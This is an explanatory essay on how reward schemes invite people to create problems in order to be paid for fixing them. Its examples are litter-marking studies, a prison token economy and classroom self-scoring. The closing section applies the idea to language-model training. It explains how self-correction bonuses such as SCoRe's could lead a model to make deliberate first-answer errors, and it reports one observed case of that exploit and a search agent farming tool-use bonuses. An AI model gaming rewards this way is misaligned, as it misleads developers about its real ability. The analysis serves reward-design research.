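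The method works because the researchers put out the marked pieces before anyone starts collecting. An inmate who doesn't know which pieces are marked has to pick up everything. When he hands in his bag, the researchers pay only for the marked pieces. A wrapper he dropped himself has no mark, so it earns nothing.

Suppose the researchers hide 10 marked pieces of rubbish among 190 unmarked ones and pay a dollar for each marked piece. An inmate cannot tell which pieces are marked, so each piece on the ground is worth 5 cents to him on average. But he knows that a crisp packet he drops himself is worth nothing. The payment b for that packet is therefore zero in the condition for a profitable manufactured problem, γ(b − r) > d + pf. The left side then cannot be above zero, so he never gains by dropping the packet to pick it up again, even if it takes no effort and nobody is watching.

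New litter also makes the search harder for everyone. If someone scatters another 200 unmarked pieces, the average value of a piece falls to 2.5 cents. The researchers still pay at most 10 dollars, however much rubbish people bring in. Household waste is unmarked too, so a bag of kitchen rubbish earns nothing, and neither does a bag of freshly dropped wrappers.

This depends on keeping the marks secret. A collector who can recognise them will take the marked pieces and leave the rest. In a 1975 experiment, La Hart and Bailey marked planted litter and asked children to find it. The reward was the only measure they tried that reduced the planted litter, but some of it turned up in a part of the site that had been clean. Burr suggests that children may have examined pieces for marks and thrown away the ones without them.

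McNees (1979), in *McDonald's Litter Hunt*, put adhesive stickers, which are easier to spot, on random pieces of litter across a town of 30,000 people. Sixty young people won prizes from the restaurant chain for taking part and finding the marked pieces, and litter fell by 32 per cent. The visible stickers may have let some collectors skip unmarked litter, but sixty people could hardly have cleared a whole town anyway.

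For larger-scale use, Hayes and his co-workers proposed radioactive isotopes that a Geiger counter could detect, magnetic tape, or fluorescent paint that shows under ultraviolet light. Burr objected that isotopes would endanger health. With magnetic tape, an inmate could use a magnet to find the prizes.

#### How collectors could still cheat

An inmate could watch where the researchers put the marked pieces, copy a mark, or steal another man's bag. If the staff threw a marked piece they had already paid for into an open bin without removing the mark, someone could hand it in again. None of these methods requires making more litter, and better security would prevent them.

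Repeated rounds are riskier because inmates can drop litter before the next marking. Suppose the staff stop bringing their own pieces and instead mark one in every twenty pieces they find on the ground each Monday. An inmate who leaves 100 pieces in a quiet corner on Sunday can expect five of them to be marked, each worth a dollar, and he knows where to look, so littering becomes profitable again. The staff can avoid this by putting out a fixed number of marked pieces, in places that do not depend on where the litter is.

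They also have to decide when to stop. If they run another round only when the grounds look dirty, the inmates as a group have a reason to keep them dirty. Each man might prefer to let others do the littering, but dropping a wrapper takes so little effort that this preference would do little to prevent it.

#### Marked litter against paid workers and bins

Bacon-Prue, Blount and colleagues (1980), in *An Evaluation of Three Litter Control Procedures*, compared rewards for marked litter with two ordinary measures at a residential institution for people with intellectual disabilities. They divided the grounds into 57 areas, sorted these into five groups by how much litter they contained, and counted litter in randomly chosen areas. After a period without any measures, they put bins in busy places, and then paid two residents to pick up rubbish. Next they put out marked pieces of litter, and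 anyone who handed one in received a dollar and had a photograph taken for display. They then returned to the bins alone, and finally to the marked litter.

Only the marked pieces noticeably reduced litter. The researchers switched back to bins and then to marked pieces again, which makes it less likely that the weather or season caused the reduction. But 130 residents collected litter for the chance of a prize, compared with two people in the paid-worker phase, so the result may show only that more people can clean more ground. The researchers also did not repeat the paid-worker phase. The photographs may have attracted some residents more than the dollar did, in which case the secret mark would have been useful mainly for choosing whom to photograph.

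The experiment therefore supports the marked-item method as a way to get an institution's grounds cleaned. It did not compare two rules for rewarding the same people, or test whether residents would have made litter if every piece had earned a reward.

### A reason not to drop litter

Removing the profit from new litter does not give anyone a reason to avoid dropping it. Under the marked-item rule, an inmate who drops a wrapper loses nothing, except that his own search becomes slightly harder. In La Hart and Bailey's experiment, rewarding children for finding marked pieces did not reduce the litter they left in a clean area. Burr points out that the scheme did not cover the children's own litter, and thinks the plastic badges given as prizes may also have been too unattractive. The table compares what different conduct earns under the three rules.

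| Conduct | Payment for each full bag | Payment for a clean yard | Payment for hidden marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a wrapper and picking it up again | Helps to fill a bag | Nothing extra | Nothing |
| Emptying a kitchen bin into the bag | Fills a bag | Nothing | Nothing |
| Throwing litter into the next yard | Nothing | The full payment, if nobody notices | Nothing |
| Picking up the last wrapper in the yard | Very little | The full payment | A small chance of a prize |
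| Not dropping a wrapper at all | Nothing | Less work to do before inspection | Nothing |

Payment for a clean yard also has a loophole, since a child can push the rubbish over the fence. Litter fell in all the yards that Chapman and Risley randomly sampled, so the children cannot simply have moved it from one of those yards to another, though they might have moved some to places where nobody counted.

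Gendrich (1982), in *A Student-Based Anti-Litter Program for Elementary Schools*, rewarded clean ground at three schools. Pupils received daily reports and diagrams showing which parts of the yard met the standard, and could earn a weekly film. Litter fell to an acceptable level at all three, and the yards stayed clean even when extra litter was deliberately added. The added litter counted against the standard until someone removed it, so pupils had the same reason to pick it up as they had for litter they dropped themselves.

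Gendrich's result cannot show how much the film contributed, because it was combined with the reports and diagrams. A reward for the whole school also gives each pupil only a weak reason to help, since a child who picks up nothing will usually see the film anyway. But a pupil who scattered litter to collect it would gain nothing and would risk losing the film for the whole school.

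## The remedies institutions used

Hidden marks work for litter because staff can put out the litter themselves, but nobody can hide a mark on an unmade bed. Staff who wanted made beds, clean floors and quiet classrooms needed other ways to keep people from causing problems in order to be rewarded for fixing them. Anyone who can make a bed can unmake it, so staff could not remove the ability to cause these problems. They could instead change what they rewarded, how large the reward was, how often a person could collect it, and the penalty for getting caught.

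The cellblock token economy at Draper, an Alabama prison, used all four, and Milan and colleagues published its rules, prices and daily results.

### Paying for a made bed

The written criteria at Draper described things a rater could see or touch. A man had got up on time if the rater saw that he was not touching any bed. His appearance passed if he was clean-shaven to the touch, with his hair combed, his shirt tucked in and his shoelaces tied. The criteria also made one man responsible for cleaning each area of the dormitory. The man in the top bunk was responsible for the dresser and the floor below it, and the man in the bottom bunk for the floor under the bed.

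The staff therefore awarded points for a condition, such as a clean floor, rather than for removing a problem. A man whose floor had stayed clean overnight earned the same 60 points as a man who had just swept his. If the staff had awarded points only for sweeping a dirty floor, even once a day, a man with a clean floor would have had a reason to drop ash on it.

Scoring was all or none. A man with one cigarette end under his bunk got none of the 60 points until he picked it up, and he got the same 60 for picking up twenty. This is an advantage over paying by the bag, where more rubbish earns more money.

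Each man could also collect points only once a morning for each task. Suppose the staff had instead paid 60 points every time someone made an unmade bed, and that making one takes five minutes. In the two hours set aside for the morning tasks, a man could have made his bed 24 times and earned 1,440 points, enough for three packs of cigarettes. Under the actual rule, the payment b in the condition for a profitable manufactured problem, γ(b − r) > d + pf, was zero after the first time, so he gained nothing by pulling off his sheets and making the bed again.

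Either safeguard would have been enough for the bed, because it was unmade every morning anyway. If the staff had paid for a made bed at several inspections, a man would have earned the most by leaving it made. For the floor, the staff had to pay for its condition, because a floor does not get dirty every night by itself.

The men had to be up by 7:00 on weekdays and finish the other tasks by 7:30. Milan and colleagues set the earlier deadline because inmates used to stay in bed until the last moment and then rush off to work. The fixed period also let everyone know when the condition of the bed stopped mattering. The rule gave the men no reason to keep their beds neat after that, so a prison that wanted neat beds at noon would have had to inspect them then too.

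Even visible criteria left some room for judgement. The officer and the researchers nearly always agreed when they rated the men together, but one morning their agreement on the men's personal appearance was only 56 per cent, although they agreed completely about the beds.

### What changed when the terms changed

Milan and colleagues put the four morning tasks through 13 phases. Praise and advice continued throughout, except while the officer was using threats.

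| Terms, in order | Days | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and advice, no tokens | 11 | 66.4% |
| Threats, curses and extra work | 9 | 63.7% |
| Praise and advice, no tokens | 5 | 68.6% |
| 60 points per task, done or not | 35 | 74.7% |
| 60 points for each task done | 28 | 86.0% |
| 90 points for each task done | 16 | 89.6% |
| 60 points for each task done | 19 | 93.6% |
| 60 points per task, done or not | 28 | 78.1% |
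| No points for these tasks | 12 | 65.0% |
| 60 points per task, done or not | 14 | 67.4% |
| 60 points for each task done | 177 | 94.1% |
| The same, after staff announced the end of the scheme | 7 | 93.7% |
| Praise and advice, no tokens | 48 | 81.3% |

The officer had proposed the threats, insisting that he could get the men to do more if the researchers let him. Over nine days, his threats made no significant difference. The researchers did not let him write disciplinary reports, so this was not a full test of prison discipline. Milan and colleagues thought that the full range of punishments might work as well as tokens, or better.

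Free points raised task completion only temporarily. The men completed 82.0 per cent of their tasks in the first half of the phase that introduced the points, but only 66.9 per cent in the second half, about as many as before. In the phase when points depended on the tasks, completion rose to 93.3 per cent by the second half. It fell when the staff stopped making points depend on the tasks and rose again when they resumed.

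The statistical tests slightly overstate the strength of this evidence because they treat each day as a separate observation, even though mostly the same men were present from day to day. Still, the men responded each time the link changed, which is more convincing than any single test. But one inmate, J.C., improved as soon as tokens arrived, even though they were free, while another, J.D., improved only when he had to earn them.

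Because the raters counted made beds, the men could not have inflated these results by making extra work for themselves. Unmaking a bed could only lower the score, whereas patients on a ward that counts only the spills they wipe up could raise the count by spilling more. Paying for a condition also protects the budget, because patients can't earn more by creating work.

Another remedy is to pay too little for mischief to be worthwhile. In the 90-point phase, the researchers raised the payment per task by 30 points and cut the pay for maintenance work by 120 points a day, so that the men could earn the same total as before. Within this range, paying more did not significantly increase the number of tasks the men completed, though completion was already above 90 per cent and had little room to improve. In a scheme that paid for repairs, the extra 30 points would have made causing damage more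 tempting.

### Points that could not change hands

Draper used no physical tokens, so there were none to steal. Each inmate had a numbered account and a book of cheques. When he earned points, a staff member told him how many to add and recorded the same amount on a master sheet. Staff posted everyone's balance each morning.

This stopped men from stealing, lending or gambling points. It did not stop a man from buying cigarettes with his points and trading them, so someone who did no work could still get cigarettes. It also did not affect the argument about manufactured problems, because a man who makes a mess and earns points for clearing it up has those points recorded in his own name like any others.

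A ward that uses poker chips can get much the same protection by marking each patient's chips with a name or colour, as long as whoever sells the goods checks the mark. Staff can also print an expiry date on tokens or devalue them by raising prices. The table compares the effects of these measures.

| Measure | Theft and lending of tokens | Trading the goods | Living off savings | Causing problems for pay |
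|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Stops them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tokens marked with the owner's name | Stops them if the seller checks | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Expiry dates | Leaves a thief less time to spend | No effect | Stops it | Makes large extra earnings less useful |
| Devaluation | Makes stolen tokens worth less | No effect | Makes it harder | Lowers the value of each payment |

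Draper introduced a kind of expiry after its inmates began saving their points. Balances soon averaged about a week's basic earnings, and a quarter of the men had more than a month's. The staff worried that men with such large balances would stop caring about earning another 60 points. From the 93rd day of the token economy, each man could carry only 600 points from Sunday into Monday and lost the rest.

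The average balance on Mondays fell from about 2,400 points to about 300, partly because the men moved points into special savings accounts that were exempt from the limit. These accounts were for goods from the Sears and Penney's catalogues, and nobody had put points in them before. On the Sunday before the limit took effect, the men transferred an average of more than 1,400 points each into them.

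The staff were acting on a fear that had not come true, since the men with the largest balances were still doing their tasks. A limit on savings also treats a thrifty man and a cheat alike, but it does reduce what someone can gain by collecting a payment again and again. If a patient can use only 600 points a week beyond what he spends each day, he has little reason to make a tenth mess once he has been paid for nine. Devaluation is cruder because it also cuts the pay for honest work. If the staff raise every price by half, a patient's savings and the tokens he earns tomorrow both buy a third less.

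The same records show that the inmates could plan. The canteen stayed closed for the first two weeks because the staff had trouble getting stock, but the staff had told the men when it would open. The men held back their spending until then and spent most of their savings on the first day. Manufacturing a problem takes the same kind of patience, so if no Draper inmate did it, an inability to plan was not the reason.

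### Slipping out without paying

Inmates paid a point a minute to leave the cellblock in their free time. They were supposed to punch a time card on the way out and again when they came back, but some men left without punching.

Every 30 to 45 minutes, the staff compared the men present with the time cards. If someone was missing, they charged him from the last time they knew he was there, and he always paid more than if he had punched out. Yet when pressed, offenders said that most absences went unnoticed and that they came out ahead of inmates who followed the rule. Milan and colleagues say it became a game in which inmates tried to guess when the next check would come.

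These men were weighing the fine against the chance of getting caught, which is the calculation in the term pf. They were avoiding a price rather than creating a problem, but this is the clearest account from Draper of inmates working out that a rule was worth breaking.

The size of the fine shows why timing mattered so much. Suppose the staff check every 40 minutes and a man slips out for ten minutes at random. They catch him one time in four and fine him 45 points on average, 40 for the time since the last check and five for the time until he returns. That averages about 11 points per trip, slightly more than the 10 he would have paid honestly. But if he leaves just after a check, he will be back before the next one and pay nothing. If an unexpected check catches him, he pays little more than the honest price, because the staff last saw him only minutes ago.

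The staff gave each man half an hour of free time off the cellblock for every day on which they had not caught him breaking the rule. He could use the accumulated time the following Sunday. They could have raised the fine, but they preferred rewards to punishments. They also considered checking more often, but they had other work to do, so they made the checks less predictable. After each check, a staff member drew one of seven cards to decide how long to wait before the next, from no time to an hour.

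Before introducing the reward, the staff caught 0.018 violations per man per hour, excluding an exceptionally high first day. During the three weeks the reward lasted, they caught 0.007. On a weekday with 22 men, violations fell from nearly three a day to about one. The rate stayed low for two weeks after the reward ended. It was back to 0.017 in three later spot checks, but by then the staff had also stopped drawing cards.

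Three spot checks are too few to show which change mattered. The measure also counts only the violations that staff detected. A man who slipped out unnoticed still received his free half-hour, so the scheme gave him a reason to stay but also a reason to be more careful about when he left. Some of the fall in detected violations may therefore reflect men leaving when staff were less likely to notice.

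The half-hour reward worked much like an extra fine for a man thinking of slipping out. At a point a minute it was worth 30 points, and he lost it if the staff caught him. He could lose it only once a day, so a man caught at five o'clock could not lose it again at seven.

### Fines and equal charges

Fines address cases where nobody traces a problem to the person who caused it or charges that person enough. Draper fined inmates for leaving without punching out, using a recreation room without paying, and overdrawing their accounts, but not for making a mess. It also charged interest of 10 per cent a day on overdrafts.

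The fine for sneaking into the television room was 60 points, the same as the price of an hour there. A man who was caught had to pay the fine and then either leave or write a cheque for another 60. If he stayed, he paid 120 points in total, twice the normal price, so sneaking in was cheaper on average as long as the staff caught him less than half the time.

A fine can also be a reward described differently. A teacher can give a pupil ten points for a quiet lesson, or hand out ten points at the start and take them back for shouting. Under either rule, a quiet pupil ends with ten points and a noisy one with none. Unsurprisingly, Ken Kaufman and Daniel O'Leary found no significant difference between rewards and fines when they compared them in 1972 among 16 pupils at a psychiatric hospital school, though with so few pupils they could have detected only a large one. *Self-management in the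 classroom* describes a later experiment in which children fined or rewarded themselves for their reading work, then swapped methods. Both methods worked. The children attempted 58 per cent more reading papers than before, and their disruptive behaviour fell by 34 per cent.

An ordinary fine for pulling the sheets off a bed applies only if an attendant sees who did it. If a ward pays 60 points for tidying a bed, it can in theory make sabotage unprofitable by taking 60 points back whenever a round finds the bed untidy again, and the attendant doesn't need to know who touched the sheets.

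For the same reason, an equal charge can be unfair on a crowded ward. A patient with a grudge could make his neighbour lose 60 points by sitting on his bed. An ordinary fine would spare the neighbour, since he did nothing, but staff would rarely catch the culprit. Draper's rule dealt with this better than either. If someone had spoiled a man's bed before inspection, the man could spend a few minutes remaking it by 7:30 and still collect all his points.

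### When pupils scored themselves

All these remedies need someone to inspect the bed or watch the class. Some teachers tried to save that labour by letting pupils decide how many points they had earned. This removes the inspection but leaves all five premises in place, so the results help to show what inspection contributed.

After comparing rewards and fines, Kaufman and O'Leary let the pupils reward themselves. According to Drabman, then a graduate student in the same group, the pupils kept behaving well.

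Santogrossi (1973), in *Self-evaluation by adolescents in a psychiatric hospital school token program*, got the opposite result with nine disruptive boys in an after-school reading class. At first the boys rated their own conduct, with nothing depending on the ratings. Their ratings agreed closely with those of the teacher and independent observers, but the boys were as disruptive as ever. They became much less disruptive when the teacher's ratings earned them prizes, but went back to their old behaviour once their own ratings earned the prizes instead.

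Epstein (1978), in *Self Control Procedure for the Maintenance of Nondisruptive Behavior*, adds that the boys overrated themselves when they could set their own points, even though they knew how they were behaving. How honestly people rate themselves when the score earns nothing is therefore a poor guide to how honestly they will do it for prizes. However, Epstein suspected that weak experimental control or poor design might explain the bad results in studies like this one.

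Drabman and a fellow student, Bob Spitalnik, thought the boys had moved too suddenly from the teacher's ratings to their own. With O'Leary, they recruited the eight worst-behaved children from a school district's special classes. The children first learned to match the teachers' ratings. After that, they received whatever points they gave themselves, unless a teacher checked their rating and found that it differed from the teacher's. The teachers picked children at random to check, and gradually checked fewer until they checked none.

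By then any child could have thrown books and still claimed full points. The children stayed well behaved and kept up their reading work. They also behaved well in a 15-minute period, chosen at random each day, when they could earn no points. With no chance of detection, pf was zero, and a child who cared only about points would have cheated, so the calculation that fits the men at Draper's time clock does not fit these children. They may have formed a habit, come to like the quieter class, or suspected that the checks would return.

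Drabman's explanation for the difference may be right, but the studies do not establish it. No one assigned any of the eight children to a sudden change for comparison. Self-reward also worked in Kaufman's class, and Drabman does not mention any gradual withdrawal of checks there.

Schoolwork is easier to check than behaviour because it stays on the page. In *Pupils' Self-Scored Arithmetic Performance*, an experiment on self-marking, pupils had to write their answers in pen so that the researchers could detect falsified ones. Hundert and Batstone (1978), in *A Practical Procedure to Maintain Pupils' Accurate Self-Rating*, had four pupils at a children's psychiatric facility mark their own arithmetic for rewards. One marked accurately throughout and got more sums right. The other three improved only for a time, but they made a large and lasting improvement when they also had to hand in their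 papers under threat of punishment for false marks.

Self-marking halved the teacher's time in both conditions. The threat of a check kept the pupils working, and the teacher still saved time by not having to mark every sum.

Something similar may explain why self-scoring did well in a home for boys sent there by a juvenile court. Wood and Flynn (1978), in *Self-Evaluation Token System Versus an External Evaluation Token System Alone*, followed six boys aged 10 to 15 for 180 days. An adult judged the cleanliness of their rooms against 15 written definitions. The boys cleaned well when a staff member inspected the rooms and awarded the points, but they soon stopped when the points stopped. When they evaluated their own rooms, they cleaned well and kept it up.

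Anyone can check a boy's report that his room is clean by looking at the room, but a report that he was quiet for the last quarter of an hour leaves nothing to inspect afterwards. This difference may explain why self-scoring kept working for rooms but failed in Santogrossi's class, although the boys, places and training also differed. It would not explain why self-scoring succeeded with Drabman's children, who were also rating their behaviour.

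### The price of the remedies

Inspection takes time. A Draper rater had two hours to inspect about 22 men's work, which left between five and six minutes for each man's four tasks, any maintenance work and any second attempt. The researchers also had to check the raters. They knew that men were cheating at the time clock but could not spare anyone to check more often. The canteen cost another 61 cents per inmate per day.

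The officers needed training as well. In a related project, most officers quickly learned to count and record behaviour reliably, but a few never did. The inmates found the trained officers friendlier and less punitive than the untrained ones, so the training may have been worthwhile in itself.

More seriously, a rule about visible conditions leaves out conduct that doesn't produce any. If an inmate talks a friend out of a fight, the cellblock looks the same as if nobody had been angry. The staff cannot pay him for the absence of that fight without paying everyone, and if they pay inmates for stopping fights that have started, they give them a reason to start fights. Milan and colleagues met the same limit when they listed 58 kinds of behaviour for observers to record. They had to redefine or drop activities such as thinking and worrying because nobody could see them.

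Rewarding what staff can see may also reward a poor substitute for the intended behavior. In one experiment at Draper, men earned 60 points for attending the hour-long television news, which the researchers hoped would keep them in touch with life outside. A staff member sat in the room and recorded who stayed, but he could not tell who was listening.

Fines and close supervision can breed resentment. Milan and colleagues argue for relying on rewards partly by citing laboratory evidence that people avoid those who regularly punish them and sometimes become aggressive, even towards bystanders. Written criteria help, because inmates who cannot predict what will please the staff tend to see the staff as whimsical or vindictive. The project also held regular meetings where the men could complain about the rules. But a man who loses 60 points over a cigarette end may still find the rule petty,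 however precisely the staff defined it.

The Alabama court's ruling on committed patients showed that the law limits what an institution may sell for tokens. Draper charged points for recreation, snacks and time away from the cellblock. An inmate with no points could still leave for meals, visits and medical care. Anyone who asked to quit the project usually moved to another cellblock within three to five days.

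Milan and colleagues concluded that the token economy had deprived the men of nothing they routinely had before. Their own observations make this hard to accept, because the men could still watch television but did so much less when they had to pay for it with tokens. Before the token economy, when television was free, the men were watching sport or entertainment in about 14 per cent of observations. The figure fell to under 3 per cent while they had to pay, and rose to more than 18 per cent after the project. Over the same periods, the share of observations in which men were lying down, wandering about or otherwise doing nothing in particular rose from 25 per cent to 32 per cent, then fell to 20 per cent.

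The researchers suggested cutting the cost of the canteen by selling extra visits and telephone calls for points. They also wrote that minimum standards for visits, mail, food and exercise must never be violated. The protection this gave would depend on where the minimum was set, and an administrator short of money would have a reason to set it low.

These limits weaken fines more than they weaken payment for a condition. If staff catch one offender in ten, a fine has to exceed 600 points to outweigh a gain of 60, and 600 points was the most a Draper inmate could carry into a new week. Many men would have had less than that to lose, and the prison could not lawfully or decently have taken their meals to make up the difference. Staff who paid for a made bed needed no such fine, because a man who left his bed unmade did not earn the 60 points.

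## Rewarding improvement in language models

Most rewards for training language models depend only on the final answer, much as the payment for a made bed at Draper depended only on the bed being made. In ordinary RLHF, for example, a response cannot get a higher reward because it improved on a worse draft.

Human preferences could still cause training to reward change. If the people comparing answers prefer those that show a mistake being caught and corrected, the reward model will learn to score such answers higher, and the language model may learn to make mistakes so that it can correct them. Developers could tell the raters to ignore these corrections.

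Training that rewards checked answers is safer still. The developer supplies the question, so the model cannot earn extra reward by making it harder and then overcoming the difficulty. The model can write a wrong line in its working and then correct it, but doing so does not increase its reward.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding models regardless of how they reach an answer teaches them to guess and then check that the guess fits, because a guess earns the same reward as a derivation. The paper leaves the training experiment that would test this to later work.

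Payment for change comes in when developers want a model to find and fix its own mistakes.

### A bonus for self-correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each mathematics problem twice. After the first answer, they told the model that there might be an error, without revealing whether there was one. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6 per cent on the first answers to 41.4 per cent on the second, because the model turned right answers wrong far more often than it corrected wrong ones.

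When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model only for a correct second answer, it learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, rather than to correct mistakes. This scores well on the training problems, but they wanted the model to learn a way of correcting itself that would also help on new problems. Their method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus for improving from the first answer to the second.

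Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α sets the size of the bonus. Two right answers earn 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If the model can reliably repair an error it made on purpose, erring first brings the higher total whenever α exceeds 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and used 10, so the totals are 2 and 11.

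The bonus subtracts as much for spoiling a right answer as it adds for repairing a wrong one. The model can still gain by getting its first answer wrong, like the pupil who can fail the September test on purpose, because the bonus measures progress from that answer and the model loses only r₁. A designer could remove this incentive by scoring the blank page 0 and rewarding progress from there as well. That adds αr₁, and the total becomes r₁ + r₂ + αr₂, which is 12 for two right answers and 11 for a wrong one followed by a right one.

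Kumar and colleagues used a different safeguard, described in an appendix. They set the discount factor between the two attempts to 0, so that only its own reward counts toward each attempt. The bonus is part of the reward for the second attempt, so it does not count toward the first.

| Reward | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
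| Both answers, no bonus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answers and the bonus, α = 10 | 2 | 11 | −9 | 0 |
| The same, with progress from a blank page | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| What the first attempt learns from in SCoRe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By the time the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed. The reward is 11r₂ − 10r₁, and the model can no longer change the second term. On average, the bonus therefore makes the second answer count eleven times as much as it would without it.

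With a discount factor γ above 0, the first attempt would also learn from γ times the later reward. Two right answers would then earn it 1 + γ, while a deliberate error followed by a correction would earn it γ(1 + α), so the error would earn more whenever γα exceeded 1. With α at 10, any γ above 0.1 would be enough. Kumar and colleagues tried a γ of 0.8, but with α at 1, so a deliberate error would still have lost reward, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. That experiment therefore does not show whether a model would learn to err on purpose.

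The model often fails to correct honest mistakes. After training, it corrected 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers and changed about 2.3 per cent of its right ones to wrong ones. Without discounting, a wrong first answer would have earned 0.145 × 11 = 1.60 on average and a right one 2 − 0.023 × 11 = 1.75, so even with a bonus of 10, an honest mistake would have been slightly worse than a right answer. But a model that knew the right answer and gave a wrong one first could correct it nearly every time and earn close to 11.

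SCoRe's second safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the first of two training stages, a heavy penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have said. In the second stage, when the bonus applies, the penalty is ten times weaker for the mathematics model, and a possible gain of 9 could easily outweigh it. The zero discount is the more important safeguard, but it is incomplete because one model writes both answers, so training on the second can also change the first.

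Accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent for first answers and reached 64.4 per cent for second answers. In a run without the bonus, first answers also reached 60.0 per cent, but second answers reached only 62.6. The bonus raised accuracy on second answers without lowering it on first answers, which is good evidence that the model was not making mistakes in its first answers in order to be rewarded for correcting them.

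The programming results are less clear. Training with SCoRe raised the share of problems that the model got wrong and then corrected from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, while the share it solved on the first attempt fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent. If training had taught the model to make errors first and then correct them, the results would show the same pattern. But the test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so the drop in first-attempt accuracy amounts to two problems.

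### Models that err first

The most direct report of a model manufacturing errors comes from Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. In their method, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges that argument and then gives a final answer. They warn that a reward for correcting a flawed first answer encourages the model to make the first answer worse, and add that this exploit is "real and has been observed in this codebase". They could see the training runs, but they don't report how often it happened or which version of the reward produced it, so nobody else can judge the size of the problem.

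Their published reward looks well balanced against deliberate errors in the first answer. Unlike SCoRe, it lets the first answer share in the reward for the whole exchange, so the amounts matter. A right first answer, a correct ruling and a right final answer earn 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. If the first answer and the opposing argument are both wrong, a right final answer earns double, for a total of 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the first answer is wrong but the opposing argument contains the right one, the total is only 1.4, so a deliberate error can at best earn as much as a right first answer.

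First answers also held up in Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments. On average over nine benchmarks, the open model Qwen3-8B got 55.6 per cent right at the first attempt, against 54.1 per cent when they trained it for accuracy alone. Gemma-2 9B got 36.9 per cent, against 37.0. A few planted errors might not show in these averages if training also made the model better elsewhere, but a regular habit of planting them very likely would.

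Abbasloo and Cheng also reran SCoRe on both models with α at 10. First answers on Qwen3-8B were slightly better than with accuracy training, at 55.3 per cent, but on Gemma-2 9B they were clearly worse, at 32.9 per cent against 37.0. The bonus may have caused the drop on Gemma. The paper describes the rewards as given per turn "with no discounting across turns". If this means that the first attempt was also credited with the later reward, a deliberately wrong first answer that was then corrected earned 11, while a correct answer that was kept earned 2. The drop may also have a more mundane cause, since SCoRe spends half its training holding first answers close to those of the original model, which leaves less time to improve them. The three Gemma runs also differed widely from one another.

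#### First answers that stop improving

A reward for repairs can do harm without any planted errors. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, studied models that answer a question about a video, look at more frames and then confirm or change the answer. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, ρ the chance of repairing a wrong one and δ the chance of spoiling a right one. Then

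final accuracy = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a
improvement = ρ − (ρ + δ)a.

Suppose that, on a second attempt, the model corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and changes 10 per cent of its right ones to wrong. One more percentage point of right first answers then adds only 0.6 points to final accuracy, because the model would have corrected some of those answers anyway, so a reward for final accuracy undervalues right first answers. The same change reduces the improvement between attempts by 0.4 points, so a reward for improvement alone penalises them.

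In one training set-up, the model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus a bonus c for repairing a wrong first answer, and the total applied to every part of the attempt. A first answer that stayed right earned 1 and a repaired one earned 1 + c, so for any positive c the model could earn a higher reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong, provided it could reliably repair the error. But first-answer accuracy changed little on three video benchmarks, by −0.1, 0 and −0.4 percentage points, while final-answer accuracy rose by 0.7, 2.3 and 3.6 points.

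The model didn't exploit the bonus because it repaired too few of its errors, only about 27 per cent even on questions where it fetched new frames. At that rate, an ordinary mistake had an expected reward of 0.27 × (1 + c), which is less than 1 unless c is above about 2.7. To do better, the model would have had to give a wrong answer when it could have given the right one, then switch to the right one, and training rewards that sequence only after the model has produced it by chance. First answers seem to have stalled because the incentive to get them right was weaker, rather than because the model learned to make mistakes on purpose.

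Lin and colleagues then rewarded each stage separately, so the first answer earned no reward for a later correction. On one benchmark, Video-MME, scores rose from 60.3 to 61.0 per cent for first answers and from 60.8 to 61.6 for final answers. Adding measures to stop training on the second look from disturbing the first answer brought the scores to 64.2 and 64.5. They ran each configuration only once, so the gains from separate rewards alone could be due to chance. All the changes together raised first-answer scores by about four points on all three benchmarks, which is less likely to be chance.

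#### Remedies that miss the first answer

A larger penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones doesn't help here. When Lin and colleagues raised it from 1.5 to 2, the model searched for new frames a third less often and its final accuracy fell. *M3-AD* (2026), which trains models to spot faulty industrial products, also rewards correcting a wrong judgement and penalises the reverse more heavily. It adds a small penalty for reflection that changes nothing, which discourages needless reflection. But both penalties apply to what happens after the first judgement, so a model could avoid them and still gain reward by getting that judgement wrong and then correcting it.

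Another common safeguard is to make extra rewards depend on a correct final answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose reward rose for 1,302 training steps while its accuracy fell, because it was collecting bonuses for behaviour such as using its tools. Giving the bonuses only for correct answers fixed this. *A-RSI* (2026) instead keeps extra rewards small enough that a wrong answer can never outrank a right one, and this ranking held in all 1,000 training tasks checked. Neither safeguard would stop a model from planting an error and then correcting it, because the final answer would be correct and qualify for every reward.

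Some methods reward only the correction of a mistake. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second try succeeds, training rewards only the text of the reflection. *ScRPO* (2025) gives models problems they previously got wrong and likewise rewards only the process of correction. Neither method rewards the failed attempt, so training does not directly encourage more failures.

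#### Empty corrections

Models might also fake self-correction, but the research so far describes a less deceptive behavior, in which the corrections change little. *PAG* (2025) reports that when a model has to revise every answer, its revisions can shrink to superficial edits of the first attempt. PAG therefore has the model check its answer first and revise only if it finds a fault. The progress bonus does not explain these superficial edits, because they don't earn it.

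Text that looks like self-correction is also weak evidence that a model can correct itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on solutions with varying proportions of real corrections, rather than reflections that merely confirmed a right answer. A higher proportion of real corrections did not make the models more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Rewarding visible correction could therefore produce a lot of it without improving the answers.

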